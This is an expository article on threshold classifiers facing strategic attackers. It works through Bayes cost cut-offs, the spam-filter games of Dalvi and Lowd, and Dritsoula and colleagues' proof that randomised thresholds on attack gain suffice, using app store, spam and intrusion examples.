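# Probability cut-offs against strategic attackers: when a threshold classifier is the best defence

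## The standard probability cut-off and how attackers undo it

A threshold classifier computes a number for each input and flags every input whose number reaches a set level. Flagging an input means classifying it as malicious and then blocking or inspecting it. Email providers run these classifiers on incoming messages, banks on card payments, and app stores on new submissions. Most inputs are harmless, and the defender (whoever runs the classifier) has to decide which ones to flag. If the defender flags too few, attacks get through, and if it flags too many, honest users lose messages and payments.

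The standard rule in statistical decision theory is to calculate the probability that an input is malicious and flag the input if that probability exceeds a ratio of two losses. This rule is correct under its assumptions, but it causes problems in security because it assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they did when the defender measured them.

### From base rate to malicious probability

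Take a spam filter. The base rate, written p, is the share of all inputs that come from attackers. Suppose it is 10 per cent, and suppose a certain phrase occurs in 30 per cent of spam and in 2 per cent of legitimate mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 are spam and 30 of those contain the phrase; 900 are legitimate and 18 of those contain it. So 30 of the 48 messages with the phrase are spam, or 62.5 per cent. That figure is the malicious probability, written q: the true probability that an input is malicious given what the defender can observe about it. Bayes' rule is the same count in general form, with x standing for the observed features:

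$$q(x) = \frac{p \, P(x \mid \text{attack})}{p \, P(x \mid \text{attack}) + (1-p) \, P(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

The rule is easier to handle in odds:

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the features are under attack than under benign use. For the phrase above it is 15, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 15 to 9. A phrase only twice as common in spam gives odds of 2 to 9, or an 18 per cent probability that the message is malicious.

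The odds form keeps the evidence separate from the base rate, so when the base rate drifts, the probability can be updated without retraining the classifier. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. In odds form, the formula replaces the old prior odds with the new ones. If spam falls from 10 per cent of mail to 1 per cent, the phrase with ratio 15 now gives odds of 15 to 99, and q drops from 62.5 to about 13 per cent.

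A real filter has only a score, which is an estimate of q. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that thresholding this estimate is suboptimal when the model that produces it is misspecified. For now, we assume the defender knows q exactly.

### The cut-off

Two amounts settle what to do with a given q. The inspection value D is what the defender gains by flagging a malicious input instead of letting it through. The false-alarm cost C is what the defender loses by flagging a benign one. Flagging an input with malicious probability q brings in qD on average and costs (1 − q)C, so it pays when

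$$qD > (1-q)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

The right-hand side is the standard cut-off. With C = 1 and D = 4 it is 0.2, so the defender should flag an input even if it is 75 per cent likely to be innocent. Choosing the more probable label amounts to using a cut-off of 0.5, which is right when the two errors are equally bad. Elkan points out that learning algorithms built to maximise accuracy implicitly use 0.5 even when one error is worse than the other.

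Elkan derives the rule from a table of four costs, one for each combination of true class and decision. C is the cost of flagging a benign input minus the cost of passing it, and D is the cost of passing a malicious input minus the cost of flagging it. Because C and D are differences, the baseline from which costs are measured doesn't matter. The decision depends only on the ratio C/D, so the currency doesn't matter either. The defender has a real choice only if both differences are positive. If flagging a benign input costs nothing, the defender should flag everything, and if catching an attack is worth nothing, the defender should flag nothing.

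Nothing in the derivation makes C/D the same for every input, and often it is not. Elkan's example is card payments. In his table, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank (it may prevent further fraud), and refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars in customer annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment of m dollars costs the bank m, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of m. So D is 20 + m, C is 20 + 0.02m, and the cut-off is

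$$\frac{20 + 0.02m}{40 + 1.02m}.$$

The cut-off is 40 per cent for a 10-dollar payment, about 15 per cent for a 100-dollar payment, and just under 4 per cent for a 1,000-dollar payment. So the bank should refuse a 1,000-dollar payment with a 5 per cent chance of fraud and approve a 10-dollar payment with a 35 per cent chance. A single probability cut-off is right only where C/D is the same for every input. It also matters that the cut-off here depends on the size of the payment, which is what a thief cares about.

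### The same rule as a point on a curve

Put the cut-off into the odds form of Bayes' rule and it becomes a threshold on the likelihood ratio: flag when the ratio exceeds

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C}{D}.$$

With p = 0.1, C = 1 and D = 4 that level is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25.

Each threshold, from very strict to very lax, gives a detection rate (the fraction of attacks caught) and a false-alarm rate (the fraction of benign inputs wrongly flagged). Plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each threshold is an operating point on it. The curve's main attraction is that it does not depend on the base rate or on the error costs, which matter only when choosing a point. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) describes the usual method of choosing one. The best point is where the slope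 of the curve equals the ratio of error costs weighted by how common each class is, which is again 2.25 with the numbers above. The defender should loosen the threshold as long as one more percentage point of false alarms adds more than 2.25 points of detection. People who set detectors for card fraud, digital watermarks and hidden messages in images routinely choose thresholds this way.

All of this assumes that P(x | attack) is fixed. Elkan states explicitly that his base-rate formula holds if the mix of inputs within the malicious population and within the benign population stays the same while their sizes change. An attacker who chooses inputs with the filter in mind breaks that condition. Lisý and colleagues give the example of an attacker guessing passwords on a server. The defender investigates any source that makes more than a certain number of login attempts per second, and an attacker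 who knows the number makes slightly fewer. The ROC curve that the defender estimated from earlier, less careful attackers then overstates the detection rate at that threshold, and the true rate may be zero.

### Three inputs and a chase

A small example, with payoffs that follow Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, shows what happens next. Each input has an attack gain, which is what an attacker earns from it before any penalty. The attacker's payoff is the gain if the attack passes, and the gain minus a fixed detection penalty if the defender flags it. In the paper's basic model, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains and recovers the penalty on detection, so the detection penalty equals the inspection value.

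The assumption that attackers keep their gain even when caught limits where the model applies. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fit ordinary spam blocking, since a blocked message never reaches a reader and earns nothing. It fits malicious apps better, because by the time a store removes one, its owner has already collected advertising money or personal data. The penalty is the future income lost to the ban. A fixed penalty also suits malicious apps, but it would not suit tax audits, where the fine grows with the amount hidden.

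Suppose an app store receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them from attackers (p = 0.1). There are three kinds of submission, which differ in how much access to the phone they request. Of the benign submissions, 60 per cent are of kind 1, 30 per cent of kind 2 and 10 per cent of kind 3. Attackers gain more from greater access, with gains of 1, 2 and 4 for kinds 1, 2 and 3. The false-alarm cost is 1, and the inspection value and detection penalty are both 4, so the cut-off is 0.2.

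| Input | Attack gain | Benign submissions per 1,000 | Malicious probability if all 100 attackers use it | Above the 0.2 cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 540 | 100/640 = 0.156 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 270 | 100/370 = 0.270 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 90 | 100/190 = 0.526 | Yes |

With no filter, every attacker uses input 3, where the gain is highest. The store measures a malicious probability of 0.526 there and zero elsewhere, so it starts flagging input 3. An attacker who stays now gains 4 − 4 = 0. Input 2 is not flagged and yields a gain of 2, so the attackers move to it.

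When the store measures again, input 2 has a malicious probability of 0.270, above the cut-off, so the store flags it. Every submission of input 3 is now honest, so its malicious probability is zero. Flagging it would only produce false alarms, so the store releases it. Input 3 again yields the attackers 4, while input 2 yields 2 − 4 = −2, so they return to their original choice. The store then flags input 3 and releases input 2, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

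The store applied the rule correctly at every step. Each time, its probabilities were right for the attack it had just seen, but the attackers had switched to other inputs by the time the new rule took effect. The likelihood ratio of input 3 goes from 10 to 0 and back, while the benign frequencies, the base rate and the costs stay the same.

The store's losses depend on whether it or the attackers adapt faster. If the store is always one step behind, it loses 200 to attacks and 90 to false alarms while it flags input 3 and the attackers use input 2. While it flags input 2 and they use input 3, it loses 400 and 270. The average loss is 480 per 1,000 submissions, against 400 with no filter at all. A store that adapted fast enough to catch the attackers every time would lose only about 80 on the same accounting, though attackers caught that reliably would be unlikely to keep to the same two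 inputs. These figures are specific to this example, but they show that a correctly applied standard cut-off can do worse than no filter.

### Dalvi and colleagues and the single adjustment

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first formal treatment of an adapting attacker, using spam as its subject. Its filter is naive Bayes, which estimates the probability that a message is malicious by multiplying the likelihood ratios of individual words as if they occurred independently. The filter then applies the standard cut-off. In logarithms, each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the message's score, and the filter flags the message if the total exceeds a set level.

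In this model, the spammer can change words, but each change has a cost. If the filter would flag a message, the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the level, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the simplest experiment, a delivered spam was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so it was worth adding up to about twenty innocent-looking words.

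The filter then adjusts for these disguises. For each message it might receive, it adds up the probabilities of the original spams for which that message would be the easiest disguise. It does not count a spam in its original form if the sender would have disguised it. This gives a corrected P(x | attack), which the filter uses in the ordinary comparison of expected losses, with the same cut-off as before.

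Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. They set a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, which together with their other payoffs puts the cut-off at about 0.85. The plain filter missed 94 spams at first and all 481 once the spammers added words. The corrected filter missed 93, and false alarms fell from two to none because it no longer suspected legitimate messages that resembled undisguised spam. With a penalty of 1,000, the plain filter missed 165 spams before the attack and all 481 after it, while the corrected filter missed 164. The correction helped less when spammers swapped words for synonyms instead of adding them, reducing missed spams from 408 to 164 at the lower penalty.

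These impressive numbers depend on a particular order of play. The spammer plans against a filter that supposedly takes no account of spammers, the filter is then adjusted for that plan, and the main analysis stops there. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that each player can adapt only once. The 93 misses are therefore against spammers who have not yet noticed the adjustment.

Dalvi and colleagues ran a short simulation of further rounds. As in the app store example, the results never settled, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values. This happened because spammers filled their messages with the words that looked most innocent, which made those words suspicious. In the next round spammers dropped them, so the words looked innocent again. The simulation was still simplified, since the spammers kept treating the filter as naive Bayes.

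Soon afterwards, Lowd and Meek (2005) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Learning*, that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They worked out how an attacker could learn enough about a linear classifier to attack it, and found efficient methods that worked on real spam data. So the assumption matters less than it seems to, at least for simple filters.

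### Where a chase can stop

A chase like this could settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Either strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a defender might flag half of all submissions of some kind at random. When the defender uses a mixed strategy, each input has a detection probability between zero and one.

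Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) include a two-by-two game that shows why both sides must randomise. An attacker either attacks or stays away, and a defender either monitors or does not. If the defender always monitors, attackers stay away and monitoring is wasted; if the defender stops, they come back. No pair of fixed choices is stable. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability C/(C + D), where C is the defender's loss from monitoring when there is no attack and D is the defender's gain from monitoring when there is one. This probability equals the standard cut-off, at which the defender has no reason to prefer monitoring to not monitoring. How often the defender monitors depends on the attacker's payoffs, not on C or D. If an undetected attack earns the attacker 1 and a detected one loses 3, the defender monitors a quarter of the time, which makes the expected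 payoff from attacking zero.

The app store has no resting point in fixed rules either, and the example is small enough to check completely. Three inputs allow eight fixed rules, from flagging nothing to flagging everything, and each leaves the attackers with a single best input:

- If the store leaves input 3 alone, the attackers use input 3. They also use it if the store flags everything, since there they at least break even.
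- If it flags input 3 but not input 2, they use input 2.
- If it flags inputs 2 and 3 but not input 1, they use input 1.

In every case, the store's rule leads to an attack for which the standard cut-off gives a different rule. For example, if attackers choose input 1, its malicious probability is only 0.156, so the store would flag nothing and the attackers would return to input 3. Dritsoula and colleagues remark that this happens in most instances of interest in their model. An equilibrium still exists, since every finite game has one in mixed strategies, but here it requires the store to randomise.

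In the other solution concept, the defender fixes its rule first and the attacker observes it before choosing an attack. This is called a commitment rule, or a Stackelberg rule after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The defender need not still prefer the rule once the attacker has responded. Lisý and colleagues think this concept describes the situation better when the classifier is public, since the attacker may then run a private copy and test attacks on it.

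If the store commits to a rule in advance, the best rule may violate the standard cut-off. Suppose it announces that it will permanently flag every submission of input 3 and nothing else. The attackers then settle on input 2. The store is now flagging an input with a malicious probability of zero and passing one with a malicious probability of 0.27, and both decisions violate the cut-off. Yet its total loss is 290 per 1,000 submissions, the lowest of the eight fixed rules. If it stopped flagging input 3, it would save 90 in false alarms, but the attackers would return to that input and the loss would rise to 400. If it also flagged input 2, the attackers would move to input 1, but the extra false alarms would raise the loss to 460. Flagging input 3 is worthwhile because it deters attacks there. The malicious probability doesn't reflect this benefit because it is computed only from the submissions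 that arrive.

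## The proof that threshold rules suffice against an adapting attacker

In equilibrium the app store must choose at random among some or all of the eight fixed rules. Some of these look perverse, such as the one that flags the least and the most intrusive apps and passes everything in between. With twenty kinds of submission instead of three, there would be just over a million rules, any of which might in principle be worth using. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the store loses nothing by randomising only over rules that flag every submission whose attack gain reaches a set level and pass the rest. With twenty kinds of submission, there are at most 21 such rules.

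Some earlier game models assumed threshold rules. Lisý and colleagues let both sides choose a threshold on a given detector. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio also assumed a threshold in a smaller version of their game, *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), where a network administrator counts a visitor's hits on a file server and chooses only the count at which to raise the alarm. The later proof starts from every possible classifier and derives the thresholds.

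### The game

The defender receives an input v from a finite set. An input may combine any number of features, such as an account's follower and post counts when a social network is looking for fake accounts. With probability p the sender is an attacker, who chooses v. Otherwise the sender is an ordinary user, and v follows a fixed distribution P(v | benign). The defender chooses a classifier c, where c(v) = 1 if it flags v and c(v) = 0 if it does not. The defender may choose any classifier, including one that no standard learning algorithm would produce.

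Write R(v) for the attack gain of v. The attacker's payoff is

$$U_A(v,c) = R(v) - D\,c(v).$$

Here D is the detection penalty, which in this model equals the inspection value. The defender's payoff is

$$U_D(v,c) = -U_A(v,c) - \frac{1-p}{p}\, C \sum_{v'} P(v' \mid \text{benign})\, c(v').$$

The sum is the false-alarm rate and C is the false-alarm cost. The factor (1 − p)/p appears because Dritsoula and colleagues divide the defender's whole payoff by p, which simplifies the first term without changing anyone's choices. Multiplying by p gives the average payoff per input.

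The attacker keeps R(v) even when caught, and D is fixed, so a flag lowers the attacker's payoff by D whatever the attack was. If a flag also wiped out the gain, it would lower the payoff by R(v) + D, which varies from input to input. Besides malicious apps, the assumption that attackers keep their gain fits fake news reasonably well, because a publisher collects shares and advertising money at once and loses credibility or the right to post only after detection.

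Honest users do not react to the filter, and both sides know the distribution of honest inputs. There is only one kind of attacker, and the defender knows its gains. With two or more kinds, the game would no longer reduce to a simple table of payoffs. Each side moves once, without seeing the other's choice, and the future affects the game only through D.

### From any classifier to a threshold

Suppose the two sides are at a Nash equilibrium. The attacker uses input v with probability α(v), and the defender mixes over classifiers in some way, possibly a very complicated one. Let π(v) be the detection probability of v, that is, the total probability of the classifiers that flag it. Averaging over both sides' random choices gives

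$$U_A = \sum_v \alpha(v)\,\bigl[R(v) - D\,\pi(v)\bigr]$$

$$U_D = -U_A - \frac{1-p}{p}\, C \sum_v P(v \mid \text{benign})\,\pi(v)$$

Both sides' expected payoffs depend only on the detection probabilities, not on the individual classifiers. For example, the store could toss a coin and flag either both inputs 2 and 3 or nothing. It could instead toss a coin and flag either input 2 alone or input 3 alone. Each of the two inputs has a detection probability of 0.5 in both cases, so each side's expected payoff is the same under either scheme.

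So the defender chooses one number π(v) for each input v, and can choose any value between 0 and 1. To flag each input with its chosen probability, the defender can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and flag every input with π(v) > u. An input with π(v) = 0.75 is then flagged in three draws out of four on average. Dritsoula and colleagues build the same mixture by listing the probability of each classifier. The flagged sets are nested, which matters later. A lower u gives a set that contains every input flagged at a higher u, and possibly more, so n inputs produce at most n + 1 different sets.

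Next, in equilibrium the defender never flags an input that attackers never use, provided honest users sometimes send it. Suppose it flagged such an input v. Lowering π(v) to zero would leave the attack term unchanged, because no attacker sends v, and would remove the false-alarm cost for v. The defender would be better off, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. The store's announced policy of always flagging input 3 violates this condition, so it works only if the store has bound itself to it.

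Then comes the step that brings in attack gain. Take two inputs v and w that honest users sometimes send, with R(v) ≤ R(w). If the defender never flags v, then π(v) = 0 and π(w) cannot be lower. If the defender sometimes flags v, then attackers must be using v, by the previous step. They would not use it if w paid better, so

$$R(v) - D\,\pi(v) \;\ge\; R(w) - D\,\pi(w), \quad\text{and hence}\quad \pi(w) - \pi(v) \;\ge\; \frac{R(w)-R(v)}{D} \;\ge\; 0.$$

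The detection probability therefore never falls as the attack gain rises. Two inputs with the same gain have the same detection probability, because neither probability can be lower than the other.

The defender draws u at random and flags every input with π(v) > u. Since π(v) never falls as the attack gain R(v) rises, the flagged inputs are always those whose gain is at or above some level. Each draw therefore gives a threshold rule on attack gain, and the equilibrium strategy is a mixture of these rules.

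Inputs that honest users never send need separate treatment, because flagging them causes no false alarms. If attackers use such an input, the defender flags it every time. Attackers would accept that only if the input offered the highest gain, since any more rewarding input would leave them better off even if it were always flagged too. If the gain is lower, attackers don't use the input, and the defender can give it the detection probability of the next more rewarding one. This keeps attackers away and preserves the order, so the result still holds.

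The proof uses the constant penalty when it compares v with w, because D must be the same on both sides of the inequality. Dritsoula and colleagues believe the method would extend to a penalty that varies with the input, if someone found another ordering of the inputs for which that comparison still worked. These steps do not use the assumption that the defender recovers exactly what the attacker loses, but it matters later for the worst-case guarantee.

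### What the theorem covers

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ classifiers and at most n + 1 threshold rules. Inputs with equal gain collapse into one, which often shrinks the problem further. Suppose an attacker has ten time slots and in each one hits one of three servers or none. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If the gain depends only on how often each server gets hit, there are at most 286 different gains. (The general formula in the paper gives 1,001, which overcounts a little but makes the same point.)

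Dritsoula and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium there is another with the same attacks and payoffs in which the defender randomizes only among threshold rules. The two equilibria also have the same detection probabilities on every input that honest users send. This shows that thresholds suffice, which is weaker than showing that the defender must use them. In their survey of earlier work, Dritsoula and colleagues put the result more strongly, writing that the defender uses only threshold strategies at equilibrium.

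The defender sets the threshold on attack gain, which is what an input would be worth to an attacker who sent it, rather than on the probability that the input is malicious. This gain doesn't depend on how many attackers have sent the input so far, so it stays the same when attackers switch to other inputs. A learned classifier instead uses the boundary that best separates past attacks from past honest use. Logistic regression, for example, always produces a flat boundary in the features it receives. If a fraudster's gain is the number of payments times their size, inputs with equal gain lie along a curve, which a straight line can't match.

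The defender also has to choose the threshold at random, because attackers would usually stay just below a fixed one. The theory gives the range of thresholds and their probabilities.

### The zero-sum game underneath

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The classification game is not zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. However, the false-alarm cost depends only on the defender's rule. Adding this cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum. The attacker cannot influence the added term, so its best inputs against any given rule stay the same, and the defender's payoff does not change. Both sides therefore have the same best responses in the two games, and the equilibria are the same. Dritsoula and colleagues call games of this type "almost zero-sum" in the 2012 paper.

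The equivalence is useful because, in a zero-sum game, each side's equilibrium strategy maximises the payoff it can guarantee whatever the other side does. Dritsoula and colleagues define the "defendability" of a defender's strategy as the payoff the defender gets when the attacker responds as well as possible. They prove that a strategy belongs to some equilibrium exactly when no other strategy has higher defendability. The defender can find such a strategy by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large.

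The defender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the attacker's payoff without the imaginary bonus can differ between equilibria.

### The app store solved

The worst-case view makes the app store example easy to solve. To hold every attacker to a payoff of at most t, the store needs R(v) − 4π(v) ≤ t for every input v. The smallest detection probability that achieves this is (R(v) − t)/4, or zero where the gain R(v) is already below t. A higher probability would only add false alarms. The total loss per 1,000 submissions for different values of t is as follows.

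| Most an attacker can earn (t) | Detection probability of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Loss to the 100 attackers | Loss to false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 100 | 135 | 235 |
| 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 360 | 360 |

The total changes linearly between neighbouring rows, so one of the rows must be the best, and it is the third. Lowering the payoff from 2 to 1 cuts attack losses by 100 and adds 90 in false alarms. Lowering it to zero would cut attack losses by another 100 but add 225 in false alarms, because the store would have to start flagging input 1, which most honest developers use.

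To get detection probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, the store flags inputs 2 and 3 with probability 0.25, input 3 alone with probability 0.5, and nothing with probability 0.25. These three rules are thresholds on attack gain, at 2, at 4 and above 4 respectively. The store could get the same detection probabilities by flagging input 2 alone with probability 0.25 and input 3 alone with probability 0.75. This is not a mixture of thresholds, so the theorem can state only that thresholds suffice.

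The attackers' mixture has to leave the store with no reason to change anything. Where the store flags an input some of the time, it must be indifferent between flagging and passing it, so the attacks it would catch must be worth exactly as much as the false alarms would cost. This gives

$$\alpha(v) = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C}{D}\cdot P(v \mid \text{benign}).$$

The factor in front is 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, the likelihood-ratio threshold that matches the standard cut-off, so inputs 2 and 3 each have exactly a 0.2 probability of being malicious. Attackers use input 2 with probability 2.25 × 0.3 = 0.675, input 3 with probability 2.25 × 0.1 = 0.225, and input 1 with the remaining probability of 0.1. The next table checks both sides.

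| Input | Attacker's payoff | Attackers per 1,000 | Benign per 1,000 | Gain from flagging the attackers | Cost of flagging the benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 4 × 0 = 1 | 10 | 540 | 40 | 540 |
| 2 | 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 67.5 | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| 3 | 4 − 4 × 0.75 = 1 | 22.5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An attacker earns 1 from every input, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. The store breaks even by flagging input 2 or input 3, and it never flags input 1 because it would lose heavily by doing so. Neither side can therefore gain by changing its strategy alone. The store loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per submission to attackers and 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.135 to false alarms, so its payoff is −0.235 per submission (or −2.35 in the paper's scaling).

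That is a loss of 235 per 1,000 submissions, compared with 290 for the best fixed rule the store could announce, 400 with no filter and 480 for the store that was always one step behind. Randomising saves money over the best fixed rule because it gets most of the deterrent effect on input 3 with fewer false alarms, and it also limits the attackers' gain on input 2.

The detection probabilities can stay the same when honest behaviour changes. Suppose honest developers submitted 10 per cent of their apps as kind 2 and 30 per cent as kind 3, instead of the other way round. Attackers would respond by sending three times as many apps of kind 3, and the store would still flag that kind three quarters of the time.

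### How much the guarantee is worth

With these detection probabilities, an attacker earns exactly 1 from any input. The store therefore loses an average of 235 per 1,000 submissions however the 100 attackers choose their inputs, whether by calculating an equilibrium or at random. Dritsoula and colleagues regard this as the main reason to use the strategy even for a defender who doubts that attackers are rational.

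The equilibrium strategy can lose more than necessary against attackers who don't adapt. If all 100 ran an old script that always submits input 3, it would still lose 235, while flagging input 3 every time would lose only the 90 in false alarms. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that a defender might first look for attackers who follow a fixed pattern, deal with those, and keep the randomised thresholds for the rest.

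The guarantee, unlike the equilibrium, also depends on the model's assumption that an attack harms the defender by as much as the attacker gains. Dritsoula and colleagues correctly point out that the two amounts can differ without affecting anyone's choices, because the defender suffers the harm whether or not it flags the attack. But the defender's payoff then depends on which inputs the attackers choose. If each malicious app of kind 1 did 10 units of harm while still earning its owner only 1, the equilibrium would be the same, with a loss of 325. But attackers gain as much from input 1 as from the others, and if they all moved there the loss would be 1,135. When a defender suffers far more than the attacker gains, which must be common in security, the strategy is still an equilibrium but no longer guarantees that the loss will stay within its equilibrium value.

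### The weights in general

The app store's solution follows a pattern that holds for any number of inputs. List the distinct attack gains in increasing order as r₁ to rₙ. The threshold at rᵢ flags inputs with gain rᵢ and passes those with gain rᵢ₋₁, so its probability is the difference between their detection probabilities. Where attackers use both inputs, they must earn the same from each, and the probability of the threshold is

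$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{D}.$$

A larger jump in gain requires a larger jump in detection to offset it. If the gains rise in equal steps, the thresholds are equally likely. The formula applies to every threshold above some starting level rₖ, and thresholds below rₖ have probability zero. On that range the attackers copy honest users by making α(v) proportional to P(v | benign), except possibly at the two ends, where α takes the remaining probability.

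The defender's threshold probabilities may also add up to less than 1. Except in the case of ties, the defender uses all the remaining probability either to flag nothing or to apply the threshold at rₖ. Dritsoula and colleagues' 2012 file-server game has an example of each. An intruder can hit the server up to seven times, gaining 1 per hit, while harmless visitors hit it only now and then. In the first example, intruders make up 20 per cent of visitors and the penalty is 15. Each threshold from two to seven hits has probability 1/15, and the administrator flags nobody the remaining 60 per cent of the time. In the second, intruders make up 80 per cent of visitors, the penalty is 10 and false alarms are cheaper. Each threshold from one to seven hits has probability 1/10, and the administrator flags every visitor the remaining 30 per cent of the time, even one who never touched the server.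 Dritsoula and colleagues checked their solutions with Gambit, a standard software package for solving games.

This structure makes the equilibrium quick to find. The defender tries each possible starting level with each of the two ways of placing the remainder, calculates the guaranteed payoff, and keeps the combination with the best one. The full algorithm also finds every equilibrium when several options tie.

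### Larger examples

The main numerical example in the later paper has a single target that a user can hit up to 100 times, with a gain of 1 per hit. Dritsoula and colleagues set the penalty at 120, the false-alarm cost at 140 and the share of attackers at 20 per cent. The number of hits by an honest user follows a binomial distribution with a mean of about 20. The defender chooses each threshold in its range with probability 1/120.

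With these numbers, the formulas give thresholds from 24 hits to 100, and the defender flags nothing with the remaining probability of about 36 per cent. So a user who hits the target 100 times, which no honest user would do in practice, still has more than a one-in-three chance of passing. Dritsoula and colleagues call this feature of the equilibrium somewhat counter-intuitive. It arises because attackers copy honest users above 23 hits, so they almost never make 100 hits either. The defender therefore has almost nothing to gain by flagging users who make 100 hits, and a detection probability of 64 per cent is already enough to make 100 hits no better for an attacker than 23.

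In practice, a defender could use the thresholds from 24 to 49 as prescribed and put all the remaining probability on a threshold of 50, so that it always flags anyone with 50 hits or more. Fewer than one honest user in a billion reaches 50 hits, so this would add almost no false alarms, and attackers could still earn no more than 23. Strictly speaking, this is not an equilibrium strategy, but it guarantees the defender the same payoff to many decimal places. The probabilities need to be right only at the lower thresholds, where the hit counts of honest users and attackers overlap.

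Dritsoula and colleagues also vary the gain per hit and the false-alarm cost. When the gain per hit far outweighs the penalty, the attacker always makes the maximum number of hits and accepts getting caught.

Their last experiment measures how much a defender gains by observing more. A network administrator can see how often a user accesses a valuable server (never, once or twice). A new sensor would also show whether most of the user's connections to other machines fail, which is typical of someone scanning a network for weak points. Each access to the valuable server earns an attacker 1. Scanning the rest of the network earns 4.1 if done aggressively, with many failed connections, and 2 if done discreetly. The penalty and the false-alarm cost are both 1, and 20 per cent of users are attackers.

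Dritsoula and colleagues compare four situations. In the first, the administrator has only the server count, and attackers know this, so they all scan aggressively. In the second, the administrator adds the sensor without the attackers' knowledge, and its payoff rises. In the third, the attackers find out and adapt while the administrator keeps the same classifier, and its payoff falls. In the fourth, both sides know about the sensor and play the new equilibrium. The administrator is then better off than without the sensor, but has lost most of the benefit it had while the sensor was secret. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that the most successful feature is one that attackers don't know about, and that a feature they can easily discover may not be worth adding.

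In this experiment, an attacker who accesses the server twice and scans aggressively gains 6.1 and keeps 5.1 even when caught, so no classifier can hold attackers below 5.1. Without the sensor, the administrator can hold them to 5.1 by flagging everyone who accesses the server twice, which includes 9 per cent of honest users. With the sensor, the administrator needs to flag only those who also have many failed connections, which includes 1.8 per cent of honest users. The penalty is so small here that a fixed threshold is stable and the administrator doesn't need to randomise. Because attackers gain 5.1 in both cases, a sensor they know about no longer reduces their gains and helps the administrator only by reducing false alarms.

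## How inspection value, false-alarm cost and attack gain set the rule

In the app store's equilibrium, inputs 2 and 3 both have a malicious probability of exactly 0.2, which is also the standard cut-off. The two figures would match whatever numbers the example used. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the formula for the attackers' mixture holds in any equilibrium, on every input whose detection probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. On those inputs attackers imitate honest users in a fixed proportion, with pα(v) = (1 − p)(C/D)P(v | benign), and everything particular to the input cancels in Bayes' rule:

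$$q(v) = \frac{p\,\alpha(v)}{p\,\alpha(v) + (1-p)\,P(v \mid \text{benign})} = \frac{C/D}{C/D + 1} = \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

The defender would always flag such an input if attackers sent it more often, and would stop flagging it if they sent it less often. Attackers send 10 of the 550 submissions of Input 1, so its malicious probability is 0.018. That is below the cut-off, so the store does not flag it.

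The standard cut-off therefore still identifies which inputs can be flagged, but not how often to flag them. A classifier trained on equilibrium data would give inputs 2 and 3 the same malicious probability, since both have a likelihood ratio of 2.25, yet the store must flag one of them a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. The ROC curve doesn't determine these rates either. It runs in a straight line with slope 2.25 from no flagging to a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, so every point on that line satisfies the usual advice to choose the point where the slope equals 2.25.

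This result uses only the defender's payoffs, so it also holds where a flag leaves the attacker with no gain, as in spam blocking. Where those payoffs differ between inputs, the share of attacks at each input settles at that input's own cut-off. In Elkan's card example, the cut-off was 40 per cent for a 10-dollar payment and just under 4 per cent for a 1,000-dollar one. If the bank refuses some but not all payments of each size, fraud should settle at those shares, so it should be rarest among the larger payments, where missing it costs the bank most.

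### Honest traffic as cover

In the app store, each input can hide C/D attackers for every honest submission. With C/D at one quarter, the 90 honest submissions of input 3 can hide 22.5 attackers, the 270 of input 2 can hide 67.5, and the 540 of input 1 can hide 135. Attackers fill the most rewarding inputs first. Once inputs 3 and 2 are full, 10 of the 100 attackers remain for input 1, well below its limit of 135. The store never flags input 1, so the gain of 1 from that input determines what every attacker earns.

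If attackers earn t and the detection penalty is F, the defender must flag the more rewarding inputs often enough to cancel the extra gain, R(v) − t. The detection probability is therefore (R(v) − t)/F, as long as that does not exceed 1. The defender's own costs and the numbers of honest users and attackers determine how attackers spread across inputs and where flagging begins, while the attack gains and the penalty determine how often the defender flags.

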